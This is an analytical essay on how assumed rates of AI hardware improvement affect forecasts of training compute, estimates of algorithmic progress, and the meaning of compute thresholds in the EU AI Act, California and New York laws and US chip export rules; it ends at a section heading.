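Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system with a given ability, then work out when a developer could afford it. This requires a rate of hardware improvement, and the rates covered so far run from about 24% to 138% a year. How much the choice of rate matters depends mainly on how fast spending grows. As long as AI companies more than triple their training budgets every year, even a large error in the hardware rate moves the forecast by only about a year. If budgets stopped growing, the same error could move it by almost two decades.

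### The three terms of training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is the product of three terms:

training compute = spending × peak operations per dollar × share of peak achieved

Suppose a developer spends $100 million renting H100s at $2 an hour each. In dense FP16, an H100 can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, or 1.8 × 10^18 per dollar. If the training run reaches 40% of peak speed, it uses 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

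The second and third terms have to refer to the same peak. If the 40% is a share of the dense speed but the forecaster takes the sparse speed from the specification sheet, the estimate is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, twice what the run would deliver. The speed also has to be for the number format in which the developer trains, because a chip's FP4 speed is a poor guide to a run in FP16.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the growth in training compute per dollar, a factor of about 1.43 a year.

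Most of the growth has therefore come from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth per year. If costs grew 3.5-fold per year throughout, they account for a factor of about 1,300, leaving a factor of less than 8 for everything else.

The factor of 1.43, or 43% a year, lies between the 30% and 49% annual growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has reported at different times, but it is too uncertain to show which is right. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth of training compute. Even if the cost figure were exact, that interval would allow a factor anywhere from 1.14 to 1.71.

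The remainder also includes more than better chips, since developers may have moved to shorter number formats, reached a higher share of peak speed or trained for longer. Longer training adds to the remainder if the cost is the purchase price of the chips, because a company that trains for 100 days instead of 50 gets twice the computation for the same money. If the cost is the rental value of the chips during the run, the cost doubles too, and computation per dollar stays the same.

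A forecast can also be too high if developers achieve a falling share of peak speed. The 49% rate is for peak speeds. If developers went from 40% of peak to 30% over four years, perhaps because memory couldn't keep up with faster processors, the speed they achieved would grow by 39% a year instead of 49%.

### How long would a thousandfold increase take?

Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run a thousand times as large would take 5 × 10^29. If the share of peak stays constant, the time it takes to get there is

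T = ln 1,000 / (ln s + ln h)

where s is the yearly growth factor of spending and h that of operations per dollar. With spending growing 3.5-fold and operations per dollar growing 49%, T is 6.91 / (1.25 + 0.40), or 4.2 years. The table gives the time in years for three hardware rates.

| Spending on the largest run | 30% | 49% | 138% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
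| Doubles every two years | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year for two years, then stays flat | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Stays flat from the start | 26 | 17 | 8 |

The first two rates are Epoch AI's earlier and current estimates for performance per dollar. The third comes from Jensen Huang's 2024 comparison. It doesn't really belong in this formula because it mixes number formats and ignores chip prices, but a forecaster who took the growth rate straight from Nvidia's chart would use it.

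The choice between 30% and 49% changes the forecast by less than five months in the top row, but by nine years in the bottom row. This is because hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in computing power while spending rises 3.5-fold a year, but for all of it once spending is flat.

Even in the top row, the hardware rate has a large effect on cost. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion today. A run a thousand times as large would cost about $300 billion if operations per dollar grew 30% a year, $190 billion at 49% and $59 billion at 138%. Even forecasters who aren't concerned about the exact date should consider whether anyone would pay that much.

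Spending has grown fast so far. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. But if Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year from $40 billion, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year after three years. That seems very unlikely without an enormous rise in revenue, so the third row of the table is probably a better guide to the 2030s than the first.

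The supply of chips is another limit. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used by the largest training runs grows fivefold. If the largest run used 2% of the available capacity today and its share doubled every year, it would need all of it in less than six years. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the chip supply but slower than the largest training runs, so developers who want to stay on the trend have to train for longer or spread a run across several sites.

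A company may also run out of electricity before it runs out of money. The forecaster then has to replace spending with energy, and operations per dollar with operations per joule. Epoch AI reasons this way about OpenAI, which tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025. After allowing for more efficient hardware, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that operations per joule rose by about a third a year. Operations per dollar improved at a similar rate, but the two rates can differ. For example, a new chip that costs twice as much and does twice the work on the same power would double the computing a company can get from a limited electricity supply, but not what it can get from a limited budget.

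### Which hardware rates did forecasters use?

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much training compute it might need by comparing AI models with brains. Her low-end estimate was based on the experience of one human lifetime, and her high-end estimate on the whole of evolution. She assumed that computation per dollar would grow by 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.

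Her hardware rate has held up fairly well. It is close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 30%, though below the 49% for recent years. Her spending assumption is much further from the recent trend. She assumed that spending would double every two years, which is growth of 41% a year, while Epoch AI reports 250%.

Cotra's median date was around 2050, and she thought reasonable people could choose inputs that gave medians from about 2040 to 2080. Those alternatives changed several inputs together, so they don't isolate the effect of hardware. By a rough calculation, if the computation a dollar buys grew by 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 21 times as much after 25 years as it would with growth of 32%. That is a big difference, but it is much smaller than the 17 orders of magnitude between her estimates for a human lifetime (about 10^24 FLOP) and for evolution (about 10^41 FLOP).

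In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, models hardware progress as a result of research instead of fixing its rate in advance. Hardware improves faster when more research goes into it, and AI systems eventually do part of that research. The metric still matters, because the modeller has to estimate how much improvement past research produced. If the historical data include one-off gains from shorter number formats, the modeller will overestimate the effect of research, and the model will forecast too much progress. The error then compounds, because better hardware allows more AI research, which improves the hardware again.

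Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, covers a much shorter period. It predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and larger production a factor of 1.65. The chip factor nearly matches Rahman's estimate of 36% annual growth in speed. The total looks too low so far, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025. Even if chips had improved by 49% that year instead of 35%, production would have had to double for the stock to triple, so chip quality is unlikely to be the main reason the forecast was low.

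Hardware plays a larger part in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), which looks ahead to 2050. Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many AI systems there might be with traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that could give them a claim to moral consideration. One of his two methods starts from the world's total computing capacity. It uses Epoch AI's rates of hardware improvement, about 30% a year for performance per dollar and 40% for energy efficiency, and combines them with five scenarios for how long progress lasts.

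| Scenario | Rise in performance per dollar | Rise in production, by value | World capacity in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The highest scenario has about 30,000 times the capacity of the lowest. Performance per dollar accounts for nine doublings of that difference and production for fewer than six, so Shiller's result depends more on hardware than on spending. That is to be expected over 25 years, because spending on chips can't keep multiplying. In his most optimistic scenario it already reaches $5 trillion a year, roughly what the world now spends on information technology.

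Shiller's scenarios don't all use the rate he quotes. In the moderate one, performance per dollar doubles three times in eight years, which is growth of 30% a year. In the most optimistic one, it doubles four times in six years and then continues "at the present pace" with five doublings in ten years, which is 41% a year. At 30%, performance per dollar would grow 14-fold over those ten years instead of 32-fold.

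The starting level also depends on the choice of metric. Shiller assumes that chip firms make the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwell chips a year, with a combined speed of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is 2.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, close to the dense FP16 speed of a B200. His table of chip speeds also lists the B200 at 18 petaFLOP/s in FP4, which assumes sparsity. Using that speed would make the starting level and every later figure seven times as high. Raising the growth rate from 30% to 49% would have about the same effect on the figure after fifteen years.

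None of this changes Shiller's conclusions much. He thinks the share of computing capacity devoted to digital minds could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, a range of four orders of magnitude. His other method estimates demand for each use separately and gives a median of about 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050. He concludes that computing power probably won't limit their number.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes its forecast without using the hardware rate. It counts the chips that manufacturers could build from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which currently limits production. It expresses the total in units of one existing chip, Nvidia's GB300, and estimates that two years of production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This method works well for 2027 because suppliers'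 plans for that year are already known. No such plans exist for 2050, so Shiller has little choice but to extrapolate.

### How forecasts count the same gain twice

Many forecasts multiply training compute by a term for algorithmic progress, meaning better model designs, training methods and data that achieve the same performance with fewer operations. The product is often called "effective compute". Estimating algorithmic progress from prices risks double counting. The price of an AI model's answer of a given quality falls when chips become better value, when models need fewer operations, and when the companies that sell access accept lower profits. Adding that fall to a separate estimate of hardware or algorithmic progress counts some of the gains twice.

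Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, try to separate these causes. They collected the lowest token prices on offer from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three tests. Then they fitted the equation

ln(cost of running the test) = a + b × performance + d × time

where performance is a transformed test score. The coefficient d gives the change in cost over time for a constant score. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

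Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of changing profit margins. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. The cost fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. They divided these figures by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left 3.2 and 3.3, or about threefold a year for algorithmic progress.

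Gundlach and colleagues made a small mistake in the last step. They took the hardware rate from Rahman, who found that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, but treated it as a 30% fall in cost, so they divided by 1.43 instead of 1.30. The table shows how much the hardware rate affects the result.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Algorithmic progress, science questions | Algorithmic progress, mathematics |
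|---|---|---|
| 43%, as published | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 30%, Rahman's rate | 3.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 49%, Epoch AI's current rate | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 138%, from Huang's comparison | 1.9-fold | 2.0-fold |

The mistake hardly matters, and the published figure happens to be close to the one Epoch AI's newer rate gives. With Huang's rate, however, algorithms would account for much less of the fall in price. The two factors in every row multiply to the same total because together they must account for that whole fall. A forecaster who takes both factors from one row will therefore get the right total even if the split between them is wrong.

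Combining figures from different sources can count the same progress twice. Suppose a forecaster reads that the cost of AI answers falls 4.6-fold a year, mistakes this for a hardware trend and multiplies it by 3.2 for algorithmic progress, which the figure already includes. The forecast then shows growth of almost 15-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, and after three years it is 33 times too high. Huang's claim of 50 times the performance per watt can lead to the same error, because part of that gain came from software.

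Forecasters should treat the threefold estimate with caution. Its 90% confidence interval for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, rather than only the best value ones, the cost fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than better hardware alone should have produced. They suggest that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. The fall also depends on how well the models perform. On the science questions, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest band fell 1.7-fold, and better hardware could explain most of that smaller fall.

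A further problem for forecasts of training compute is that these are the costs of running a model. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and sell similar performance for much less. That doesn't make the large model any cheaper to train.

Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fall range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they counted every token a model used. Recent models often cost less per token but use many more tokens while reasoning, so the price per token exaggerates how much cheaper answers have become. Even so, research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that AI prices are dropping faster than those of any earlier transformative technology.

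### Why one measure grows 2.5-fold and another 4.6-fold

Two of Epoch AI's figures from late 2026 show different growth rates because they measure different things. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter, counted in operations, has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity of all the chips sold to date, scored by how well they run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year.

The total computing power sold to date can grow faster than annual sales. Suppose firms sell 10 units in the first year, and sales then grow 2.5-fold each year. Annual sales over four years are 10, 25, 62.5 and 156 units, and the running total is 10, 35, 97.5 and 254. The total grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth, approaching the growth rate of sales. Real figures show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in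 2025, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold. It also found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

By 2026 this effect was small. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the 4.6-fold growth with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing capacity, which is barely more than the 2.5-fold growth in sales. Nearly all of the difference between 2.5 and 4.6 therefore comes from the index used to calculate the higher figure. That index also counts memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

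Including memory makes growth look faster, even though memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than computing speed over the long run. This is probably because of the switch from eight-GPU servers to racks of 72 linked GPUs, which raises the number of tokens each GPU produces but not its FLOP/s.

Which figure to use depends on the forecast. Growth in operations is the safer choice for forecasting the size of future training runs, because training depends more on arithmetic. Li's index is more relevant to the number of agents the world could run. But it would be a mistake to extend the index's 4.6-fold growth very far, because it covers a single year in which customers were making a one-time move to a new kind of system. Over five years, growth of 4.6-fold a year gives a 2,100-fold increase, while growth of 2.6-fold a year gives a 120-fold increase.

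The growth in sales may not last either. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A forecaster who fitted a trend just before a new generation arrived would get a lower growth rate than one who waited six months.

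### Forecasting from measured abilities instead

One objection is that many recent forecasts hardly use hardware trends. Forecasters in 2020 had few good measurements of general AI ability, so they had to reason from computing power and comparisons with the brain. Now they can extend trends in what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

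The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, built METR's measure into the model it published in December 2025. The model takes growth in computing power as an input and lets it slow over time, but it uses the trend in task length to estimate how close AI is to automating programmers' work. If AI can automate that work within a few years, while spending is still growing fast, hardware progress at a rate of 30% instead of 49% would delay the automation by months at most.

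A forecast based on hardware can miss a change in the pace of AI progress, as Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities shows. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A forecaster could not have predicted the change from the growth of training compute or the price of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points in November 2026, which was above the faster trend. Rising from that score to 200 would take less than two years at 14 points a year and more than four years at 6.

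This is a good argument for near-term forecasts, but trends in ability include the effects of better hardware and higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their tests had risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. When they held that cost constant, progress on the science questions was about half as fast among models that were the best value at release. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming. It disappeared among the seven models that had set records on the science questions, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

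If AI companies had to stop raising their spending, progress on some abilities would probably slow, and a forecaster who had extended the past trend would be too optimistic. To estimate how far off the forecast would be, the forecaster would need to know how much more computation a fixed budget buys each year.

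## Do training compute thresholds in law keep their meaning as hardware improves?

The European Union, California and New York have each set a training compute threshold above which AI developers take on extra duties. These thresholds stay the same until lawmakers amend them, whereas forecasters can revise a rate of hardware progress whenever new data come out. As hardware improves, the thresholds become cheaper to reach and gradually cover developers with smaller budgets. The unit of compute also changes, because newer chips get much of their speed from shorter number formats, and lawmakers have to decide how to count those operations.

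### The thresholds in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | Developers can contest the classification | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Some duties only for firms with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Similar revenue test | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
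| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

Under EU law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The cited text of Article 51 includes the amendments of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became applicable on 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026) and left the threshold unchanged.

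California's threshold counts the compute used in any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that only developers above the revenue limit must publish a framework for managing risk, and that the definitions are up for revision every year. In New York, every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Federal law could still override both state laws, since the Trump administration is promoting national AI legislation to replace the patchwork of state rules.

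### The falling price of a threshold run

At 40% of the H100's dense FP16 speed, 10^26 operations take 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $174 million at $2.50 an hour. The table shows what the same computation would cost four years later at different rates of improvement.

| Yearly growth in operations per dollar | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Today's cost | $17 million | $174 million |
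| 30% | $6.1 million | $61 million |
| 49% | $3.5 million | $35 million |
| 69% | $2.1 million | $21 million |
| 138% | $0.5 million | $5 million |

Epoch AI's earlier and current estimates are 30% and 49% a year. Zheng and colleagues found 69% when they counted each chip's shortest number format, and Huang's 2024 comparison gives 138%. At $61 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would still be too expensive for nearly everyone except large companies and well-funded start-ups. At $35 million, more start-ups could afford one. At $5 million, many small firms and perhaps a group of universities could too. A developer with $10 million to spend would have to wait about eleven years at 30%, seven at 49% and three at 138%.

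Crossing the compute threshold matters more for a small firm in the EU than in California or New York, which apply some of their duties only to firms with large revenues. The AI Act's threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up that spent $3.5 million on a model above it would have to assess systemic risks unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed none.

The starting price is uncertain too. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming an H100 rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. At that rental price, $70 million is enough only if each H100 reaches about 72% of its dense FP16 peak, or 36% of its FP8 peak, so the estimate is more plausible for a developer who trains in FP8.

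Hardware progress has much less effect on how far the threshold falls behind the largest models, because most of the growth in their training compute comes from higher spending. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will use 625 times as much compute in four years. Slower hardware progress would keep small developers below the threshold for longer, but the threshold would still soon be far below the largest models.

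### Does an FP4 operation count as much as an FP16 one?

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The full definition, which Pinsent Masons quote, doesn't specify a number of bits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an FP4 operation counts the same as an FP16 operation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

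The definitions in California and New York don't mention precision either, so the natural reading is the same. Unlike the AI Act, they also include integer operations. Heim and Koessler recommended that the EU refer simply to "operations", so that the threshold would still work if developers moved to another kind of arithmetic. Under the current Act, a developer who trained partly with 4-bit integers could try to argue that those operations don't count.

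The guidelines let developers estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak the run achieves. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 Rubin GPUs for 30 days at 40% of peak. In dense FP16, the run comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. In FP8 it comes to 1.8 × 10^26 and in FP4 to 3.6 × 10^26, although the machines and the time are the same.

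The other method, for typical large language models, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This formula doesn't contain the number format. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP in FP16 or in FP4. A shorter format therefore doesn't push a given model over the threshold. It makes the run cheaper, and the developer may then decide to train a bigger model.

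The number formats developers train in affect which hardware rate a lawmaker should use. Epoch AI's 49% is based on TPP, which gives short formats less weight than the law does. If developers learn to train in the shortest format each chip supports, the price of reaching a legal threshold will fall faster than 49% a year, and Zheng and colleagues' 69% will be the better guide.

A regulator could instead weight operations by their number of bits, as TPP does. Then 2 × 10^26 FP4 operations would count as 5 × 10^25 FP16 operations and stay below California's threshold. But developers could cut their reported compute by three-quarters just by switching from FP16 to FP4, even if the model were equally capable. Counting every operation equally prevents this, though it may overstate the size of a run whose low precision makes the model worse.

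Developers can still make large mistakes with the hardware formula. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% of a 989 teraFLOP/s peak, the dense FP16 speed, and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained in FP8 and reached the same share of the FP8 peak, the true total would be twice as high. The guidelines accept an error of only 30%, so using the speed for the wrong format, or a sparse speed for a dense run, would exceed the margin.

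FP4 operations can count toward the threshold even if a developer trains in a longer format. Developers must include the computation they use to generate training data that isn't public, even if they discard most of the results, and newer chips can run the model that generates the data in FP4. But when developers distil a large model into a small one, they don't have to count the computation that trained the large one. The small model can therefore stay below the threshold even if the large model is far above it.

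### What is "increased hardware efficiency"?

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It doesn't specify how to measure efficiency or whether the thresholds should rise or fall.

If the Commission raised the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in line with four years of hardware progress, growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar would bring it to 4.9 × 10^25. Rahman's 40% a year for energy efficiency would give 3.8 × 10^25, and the 138% from Huang's comparison would give 3.2 × 10^26. If the Commission accepted Huang's claim of a 50-fold gain in performance per watt, a single generation of chips would justify a threshold of 5 × 10^26, about the compute used to train Grok 4. Using the metrics that chip firms advertise would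 therefore exempt many models that would stay in scope under the more conservative estimates.

Heim and Koessler call the reference to hardware ambiguous and suspect that it reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper operations allow more developers to afford training a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make that model any more dangerous. The increase in developers may be a reason to raise the threshold, which would spare small firms and regulators some work, though Heim and Koessler point out that regulators who raise it accept more risk.

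Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, in four years a developer would need only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. Heim and Koessler treat this as the fastest rate at which the threshold might have to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. Better algorithms also let more developers build a model of a given ability, so a lower threshold could cover many of them.

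If the threshold is meant to reflect the state of the art, there seems to be a case for raising it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models. The guidelines add that "high-impact capabilities" isn't a fixed level and should change as models improve. A developer can already argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, but it must notify the Commission and supply evidence. This could spare a firm whose model is only slightly above an outdated threshold, though each case creates work for the firm and the Commission.

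LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The threshold was still 10^25 in July's consolidated text.

### Thresholds in dollars

A threshold in dollars has the opposite problem, since it exempts ever larger training runs as hardware gets cheaper. On the assumptions above, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP today. After four years it would buy 2.8 × 10^26 if operations per dollar grew 49% a year, and 1.8 × 10^27 if they grew 138%. The threshold would still exempt developers with small budgets, but it would also exempt models far larger than any the lawmakers had in mind.

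California nearly adopted such a rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost $174 million and meet both conditions. If operations per dollar grew by 49% a year, the cost would fall below $100 million in about 17 months. After that, the dollar limit would decide which models the law covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the $100 million limit.

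A dollar threshold also depends on the rental market. An H100 run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million if the rent fell below $1.44 an hour per chip. A chip shortage could then raise the rent enough for the law to cover an identical run again.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million test too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to replace the compute-cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue requirement. Revenue doesn't depend on the price of chips, but it is a weak indicator of a model's size, since a research company with rich investors and no product could train a very large one. The California Legislature acknowledges a similar gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), writing that models from smaller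 companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### Is training compute a useful filter?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy" because none of these links is reliable. But developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. At least with the same algorithms, developers also can't easily use less of it without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler therefore think crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine most of the safety measures.

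Sara Hooker is more critical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of another number. She also argues that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters.

That example is weaker than it looks, because a model's parameter count doesn't determine its training compute. In the Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. Still, Hooker is right that better data and training methods let developers achieve more with the same number of operations, and Heim and Koessler agree.

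Hooker also complained that the laws didn't say how to count FLOP for models with lower-precision number formats, among other cases. The Commission's guidelines have since answered much of this for the EU, but her objection to the choice of thresholds still stands. Heim and Koessler say the right threshold is highly uncertain, and they offer only a rough way to choose one, based on whether a regulator wants to cover models below, at or beyond the current frontier.

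Cheaper hardware creates another difficulty when developers use it to run models for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if it used enough computation while answering. This effect could be large because the cost of generating tokens has fallen faster than the cost of operations. It has limits, though, since a model like GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. A threshold that included computation used while answering would be much harder to enforce, because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer trained it.

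### How many models will cross each line?

When Hooker wrote her essay in 2024, no publicly released model was known to have crossed 10^26 operations. By April 2025 two had, and about 30 had crossed 10^25, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

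| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning first projected the total computation available for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 30–40% of it to training released models, then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Better chips account for little of the growth. If chips improve by 35% a year, they alone would multiply the total by 3.3 over four years, while the projected total grows about 280-fold.

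Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weak evidence because they had built the model using data from the same years. Their forecasts may be too low, since the dataset includes only notable models. But the laws could cover fewer models, because some developers don't offer theirs in the EU or the US.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, though the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35.

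Hooker would prefer to rank models by an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, and to examine the top 5–10% each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, also suggests dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops AI models and employed Hooker as head of its research lab, so it has a commercial interest in which models the law covers.

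Relative thresholds address workload better than they address risk. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a model that sets the record today will fall outside a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the record in about 17 months, even though it is as capable as before. That is reasonable if the main danger comes from unfamiliar abilities at the frontier. But if models become dangerous at a particular level of ability, the rule will stop covering them just as they become cheap enough for many more developers to train.

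## What happens when an export rule is written in terms of a chip metric?

The EU, California and New York set compute thresholds for models, whereas US export rules set limits for chips. The main measure is TPP, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A firm needs a licence to sell a chip above the limit to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, has changed the metrics several times since 2022. Nvidia responded to the first two versions by designing chips for China that were weaker on the specifications the rule measured but not on most others.

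| Rule | What it measures | Nvidia's chip for China | What Nvidia lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of at least 4,800 and input/output bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | Input/output bandwidth, and FP64 speed on the H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP of at least 4,800, or a lower TPP with a high performance density | H20 | TPP |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth per mm² of memory sold separately | H20 | Nothing further |
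| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 | Nothing |
| November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP in a data centre for Chinese companies | – | – |

The January 2026 limits mark the chips that BIS may approve, while the earlier ones mark the chips it restricts.

### From the A800 to the H20

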